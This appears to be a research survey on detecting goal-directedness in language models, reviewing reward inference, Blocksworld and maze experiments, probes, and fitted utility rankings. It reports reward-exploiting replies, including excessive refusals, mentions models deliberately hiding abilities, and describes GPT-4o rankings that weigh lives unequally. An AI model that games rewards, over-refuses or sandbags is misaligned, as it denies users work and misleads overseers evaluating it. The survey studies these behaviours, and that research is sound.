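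Their results also show that a goal can fit a model well even when the model barely pursues it. The reward inferred for the larger model is more accurate, although training hardly changed how often that model was toxic. A score like MEG that used the model before training as its baseline, instead of pure chance, would rank the two models in the opposite order. If we take the percentages as the share of toxic replies and treat all prompts alike, each reply adds an average of 0.017 nats of evidence for the goal of avoiding toxicity in the smaller model and 0.0006 in the larger. To collect 6.9 nats, the tester would need about 400 replies from the smaller model or about 11,000 from the larger.

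When Joselowitz and colleagues started from a badly trained 70-million-parameter model, the inferred reward was no more accurate than guessing. This accuracy is useful for checking whether training has instilled an intended goal, but only if someone knows what that goal was.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many reward functions fit about equally well. Eight versions from different stages of the same search all performed well, but some heavily penalized toxic sentences while others heavily rewarded non-toxic ones. They see this variety as a strength because it offers a choice of plausible preferences, but it also gives an auditor reason for caution, since the versions could lead to different choices when toxicity has to be weighed against something else.

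Beigi and colleagues treat a whole reply, rather than a token, as a single action. A soft-optimal policy divides the weight of each reply by the total weight of all possible replies, which nobody can add up. They avoid computing this total by giving a network a small set of replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and the rest from the model before training. The network learns to score the trained model's reply above the others. The unknown total is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the replies are compared. For example, if the trained model's reply scores 2 and three others score 0, the network gives it a probability of e² / (e² + 3), or 0.71.

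This method needs only samples from the two models, with no environment or retraining, so it takes much less computation than MEG or causal discovery. When Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, the new models performed about as well as the originals, with win rates within two percentage points of 50% in direct comparisons. That is encouraging, although two models can win equally often and still behave differently.

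The reconstructed rewards were also used to detect replies that exploited flaws in the original reward, such as needless length or excessive refusals. Given one exploiting reply and one ordinary reply, this method identified the exploiting one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for methods based on the original reward score. The test covered three kinds of exploitation that researchers already knew about.

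The method finds the reward that best explains a change in behaviour. How easily the network picks out the trained model's reply can be expressed as a number, but that number measures how much training changed the model, whether or not the change had anything to do with a goal. The comparison also removes whatever the two models have in common. If the model already had a goal before the first set of samples, and training didn't change that goal, it would not appear in the reconstructed reward. Using random behaviour as the baseline, as MEG does, would avoid this problem. But almost any sensible reply is easy to tell from random tokens, so the network would mostly learn what ordinary text looks like.

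## What has measuring goal-directedness in language models shown?

Comparing a model before and after training, as in the reward-inference work above, shows what the training changed. Other researchers study how a finished model behaves towards a goal. Most state the goal in the prompt, so their studies do not scan for unknown goals. But the studies do show what goal-directed behaviour looks like in a language model, and how easy it is to confuse with something else.

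### Lack of skill or lack of pursuit?

A model told to build the tallest tower it can may build a mediocre one because it is unable to do better or because it doesn't make much effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates the two explanations by also testing the model on each part of the task. The experiments use Blocksworld, a simulated world where a model moves blocks by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The simplest task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

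Measuring repeatedly makes comparisons much more accurate. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm tall, a model that measures each block once will pick the wrong one as taller about a third of the time. With 16 measurements of each, it will be wrong about 4% of the time.

To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to state the height of one block. They recorded its errors and then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation they added some of these errors to the true heights and chose the two blocks that then seemed tallest. The average result is what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully during the tower task as it did in the separate one. The goal-directedness score is

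GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm. Its score is 1/2. A model that measures only well enough to average 16 cm would get the full score of 1 for the same towers.

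In the other three tasks, the model divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, it only has to name the best division. In the second, it also has to build the towers, although 20% of its actions go wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. In the third, it also has to measure the blocks. The researchers again tested the component skills separately, for example by counting how many different divisions a model could think of.

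They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. In the building task, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could carry out a given plan almost perfectly in the separate test, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to devise the plan.

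The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Eight models in one toy world are limited evidence for this, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

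The method relies on the model trying hard in the separate tests. If the model measured as carelessly in those tests as in the longer task, it would seem less skilled, and therefore more goal-directed. The researchers assume that short tasks demand less motivation than long ones. That is plausible for a model that skips steps to save effort, but not for one that deliberately hides its abilities.

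For a scan, the shortfall is the most interesting part of the result. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, and the researchers point out that developers may also have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals. A low score may therefore result from a goal that the tester did not name, but the tester can't tell from the score what that goal is or whether the model was just careless.

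### The agent and the useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also gives the model its goal, which is to reach a marked square in a maze. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole maze as text and chooses one step at a time. The researchers generated 300 mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the agent ten times in each. About 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest.

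More mistakes in larger mazes could mean that the agent was pursuing the goal less strongly or just navigating less well. The researchers therefore also reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which leave the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. An agent that simply went right and down out of habit would have failed many of the altered mazes, so the result is good evidence that the agent was responding to where the goal was.

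The agent was less robust to an object that looked like a goal:

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

When a locked door was in the way, the agent always fetched the key first. Without the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the few moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. These moves towards the key were about one in 50 of all moves, and some random mistakes would have gone that way too.

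In the maze with two paths, the agent took the key about two thirds of the time. That is well above the half expected by chance, if it had no other reason to prefer one path. The proper comparison is how often it took the same path when there was no key, which the main results do not include. The lower success rate with the key present means little, because the percentages correspond to 70 successes out of 98 with the key and 74 out of 98 without it.

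The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the agent's tendency to take the key is a small example of what a scan is meant to find, since nobody asked the agent to collect keys. But the researchers found this tendency by putting a key in the maze and counting how often the agent took it, so they had to suspect the tendency first.

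### What the probes read

The same researchers looked for information about the maze in the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from these numbers. For each square of the maze, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The researchers recorded the activations twice, just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

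In 11-by-11 mazes, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Its map placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but often missed walls.

Reasoning changed what the probes could recover from the model's activations. The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But for sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. They gave the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout of the maze to the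 next step. The results fit that explanation, although some of the improvement on the first move is unsurprising. The model has practically settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, though the probe still got a third of these moves wrong.

The recovered maps also offer a way to judge mistakes, since a bad move may be a sensible attempt to reach the goal if the agent is wrong about where the goal is. On average, 57.9% of the agent's suboptimal moves would have been optimal in the maze as the probe recovered it. This is the study's most interesting result for attributing goals, but it lacks a baseline. A map that misplaces the agent or the goal will make some bad moves look good by chance, and testing maps with random errors of the same size would show how many. Across all moves, the true maze explained the agent's behaviour better than the recovered one, with about 87% of moves optimal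 in the true maze and 82.5% in the recovered one. The order reversed when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but more candidates make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

A probe can read information that the model does not use. To check for this, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Replacing them in a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. A model that only had to describe the maze would presumably also represent where the goal was.

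### Ranking outcomes without naming a goal

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to a scan, because they tried to infer what a model values from its choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question and also reversed the order of the options.

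To turn the answers into a utility function, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

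Unlike the tailored utility functions at the start of this report, this one can fail to fit a model's choices. It has only 1,000 adjustable numbers to cover 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, and the researchers tested it on choices they had not used to fit it. If a model chose at random for each pair, no utility function could predict those test choices better than chance.

The larger models' preferences were much more coherent than random choices, which would often form cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. The utility functions also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more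 than 60% of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, though as far as anyone knows, nobody trained it to have this preference. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems of their own.

The method discovers a goal in the sense that the researchers did not specify one, but it can only rank outcomes that somebody has listed. A model that cared most about something absent from the 500 descriptions would still produce a ranking of them, and the ranking would not reveal what was missing.

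### The ranking changes with the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o had valued lives unequally because it was forced to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that added "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

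This does not prove that the model is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such preferences if asked outright, and a developer may well have trained it to give a neutral answer. Their forced choices can also detect some kinds of indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. They averaged over both orders, which counts a constant "A" as a 50–50 preference, and this made the utility functions fit much better. But a tester who wants to know what GPT-4o values still has two procedures that give opposite results for the same question, and needs a reason to trust one more than the other.

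The task in which a model makes a choice can also affect its measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that their rankings hardly changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or put them after long software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. With 50 outcomes, the broad order across categories stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would exchange one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if a model's choices in a news article implied that one life in one region was worth ten in another, a shift of that size could make it worth about 25, or about four, in a Reddit post.

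In a related test, they had the models rank 15 countries by traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. They compared the rankings for each pair of contexts, and 111 of the 300 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. So a model that is more coherent within one kind of question is not necessarily more stable across situations, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

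### Do coherent choices show pursuit of anything?

Suppose someone asks a model which city is farther north in every pair from a list of 500 cities. A good model's answers will be highly coherent, with almost no cycles, and latitude will predict them very well, but nobody would conclude that the model wants to go north. Coherent answers show that the model applies a consistent scale, but not that it will act to bring about outcomes that rank higher on that scale.

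A model's MEG score depends on whether the target variable is its answer or an outcome in the world. A utility function that predicts a choice between two options 94% of the time gains about 0.47 nats per choice over chance, out of a possible 0.69. That looks like a high MEG when the target variable is the answer itself, but it scores the model against its own text, which is uninformative for the reasons already given. The model only picks a description, and no one receives a kayak as a result, so the score is zero if the target variable is whether anyone receives one.

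Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for the outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the functions predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Each comparison used two versions of the same task, one offering an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models, which were not told what the writer had been offered, judged which piece of writing was better.

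The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| First version | Second version | First version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No such plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
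| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 comparisons, the preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect on these tasks is small. Larger differences in utility did not improve the work, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better with an offer to save 1,000 lives than with no offer.

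This experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test of agency. Within the prompt, the researchers changed the consequences of good work and checked whether the models' behaviour changed. By that standard, the fitted utilities did not describe goals that the models were pursuing in these tasks.

The harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion because the models did respond to a stated consequence, doing worse work when success would fund a harmful cause. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They excluded outright refusals, but the effect may still be a weaker form of refusal triggered by the wording. It could also be a real tendency to avoid contributing to harm, in which case a preference did act as an incentive. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

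Writing quality may also be the wrong behavior to measure. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. They did not test the latest frontier models, and the sponsor's offer was only a sentence in a prompt, so a model might have had no reason to believe it.

A better test would observe choices that the model treats as real. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore studies choices between real-world tasks, and criticises earlier work for counting answers to more detailed hypothetical questions as revealed preferences. It also cites a 2026 study that examined revealed preferences directly and found only moderate coherence. If that result holds up, some of the coherence in the stated preferences comes from how the questions were asked.

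### Does looking inside remove the need to name a goal?

Behaviour alone leaves some goals ambiguous, so researchers have also looked for evidence in networks' internal states. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utility functions did, which makes it harder to dismiss the rankings as a quirk of the final answer. But the researchers trained the probes on the same kind of choices, about outcomes that they had written, so the probes could only recover the ranking that the questions had already produced. Predicting a quantity accurately from activations also does not show that the model has a goal of increasing it, just as an accurate probe for latitude would not show a wish to go north.

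The maze study has the same limit. Its probes found the goal square because the researchers had trained them on thousands of examples with that square labelled "goal". A probe for keys would have needed labels for keys. In general, researchers can only use a probe to test for something they have already thought of, but a scan is supposed to help when nobody has thought of the right thing to test for.

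MacDermott and colleagues proposed extending MEG so that the utility function depends on the network's hidden states (its activations). The tester would then not have to choose a concept. This would help most with systems that have mistaken beliefs. For the mouse that always stops one square short of the cheese, a utility function of position gives the wrong goal. If the mouse had an internal state for "I have reached the cheese", a utility function of that state would fit its behaviour and give the right goal. Many of the suboptimal moves in the maze study made sense on the recovered map, which suggests that this kind of error occurs in language models.

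However, the proposal runs into the problem of tailored goals. A language model reads its own earlier output, so its later hidden states contain a record of what it has written. A utility function of those states could reward exactly the text the model produced, so every predictable model would score highly. The tester would have to remove that record from the hidden states without removing the information she was looking for, and nobody has shown how to do this.

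Using hidden states also gives the search many weights to adjust. Each layer of GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers per token, so even the simplest utility function, a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, has 2,880 weights. By the rule of thumb of half a nat per adjustable weight, it could gain about 1,440 nats by chance over a long record. The search also requires knowing what the hidden states would be if the system behaved differently. For a language model, the tester can find this out by feeding it text that another policy wrote, but she has to run the whole network each time.

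If the search succeeded, it would return a list of weights, and the tester would still have to work out what goal they represented. She might look at which texts raise the utility most, or compare the weights with those of probes for familiar concepts. She could therefore find evidence of a goal before having to name it, which would be progress for a scan even if the name she chose was only roughly right.

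### No formal method has reached a large model

No published work appears to have applied the Bayesian comparison, causal discovery or MEG itself to a large language model as of early October 2026. The maze study would be a natural place to start because the computation is feasible there.

Although the agent in that study is a language model, its world is a small Markov decision process with at most 225 squares, about the scale of the gridworlds in the 2018 and 2024 papers. The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the evidence. Under the error model of Orseau and colleagues, and assuming a single best direction at each step, the known goal would gain about 1.2 nats per step over chance in the smallest mazes and 0.6 in the largest. Not knowing which of 225 squares was the goal would subtract at most 5.4 nats from the total. After that subtraction, about 20 steps in the largest mazes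 would still leave 6.9 nats of evidence. Evidence would accumulate more slowly on squares with two equally good directions, but the study recorded 3,000 runs.

Recovering the marked square without being told about it would be an easy test, because the prompt tells the agent to go there. Recovering the key would be harder, because it influenced only a small share of the agent's moves in the maze without a door, and a search for the single best-fitting goal would probably treat those moves as noise. If the key's location varied between mazes, the tester would also have to include that location among the target variables, as with the mouse's cheese.
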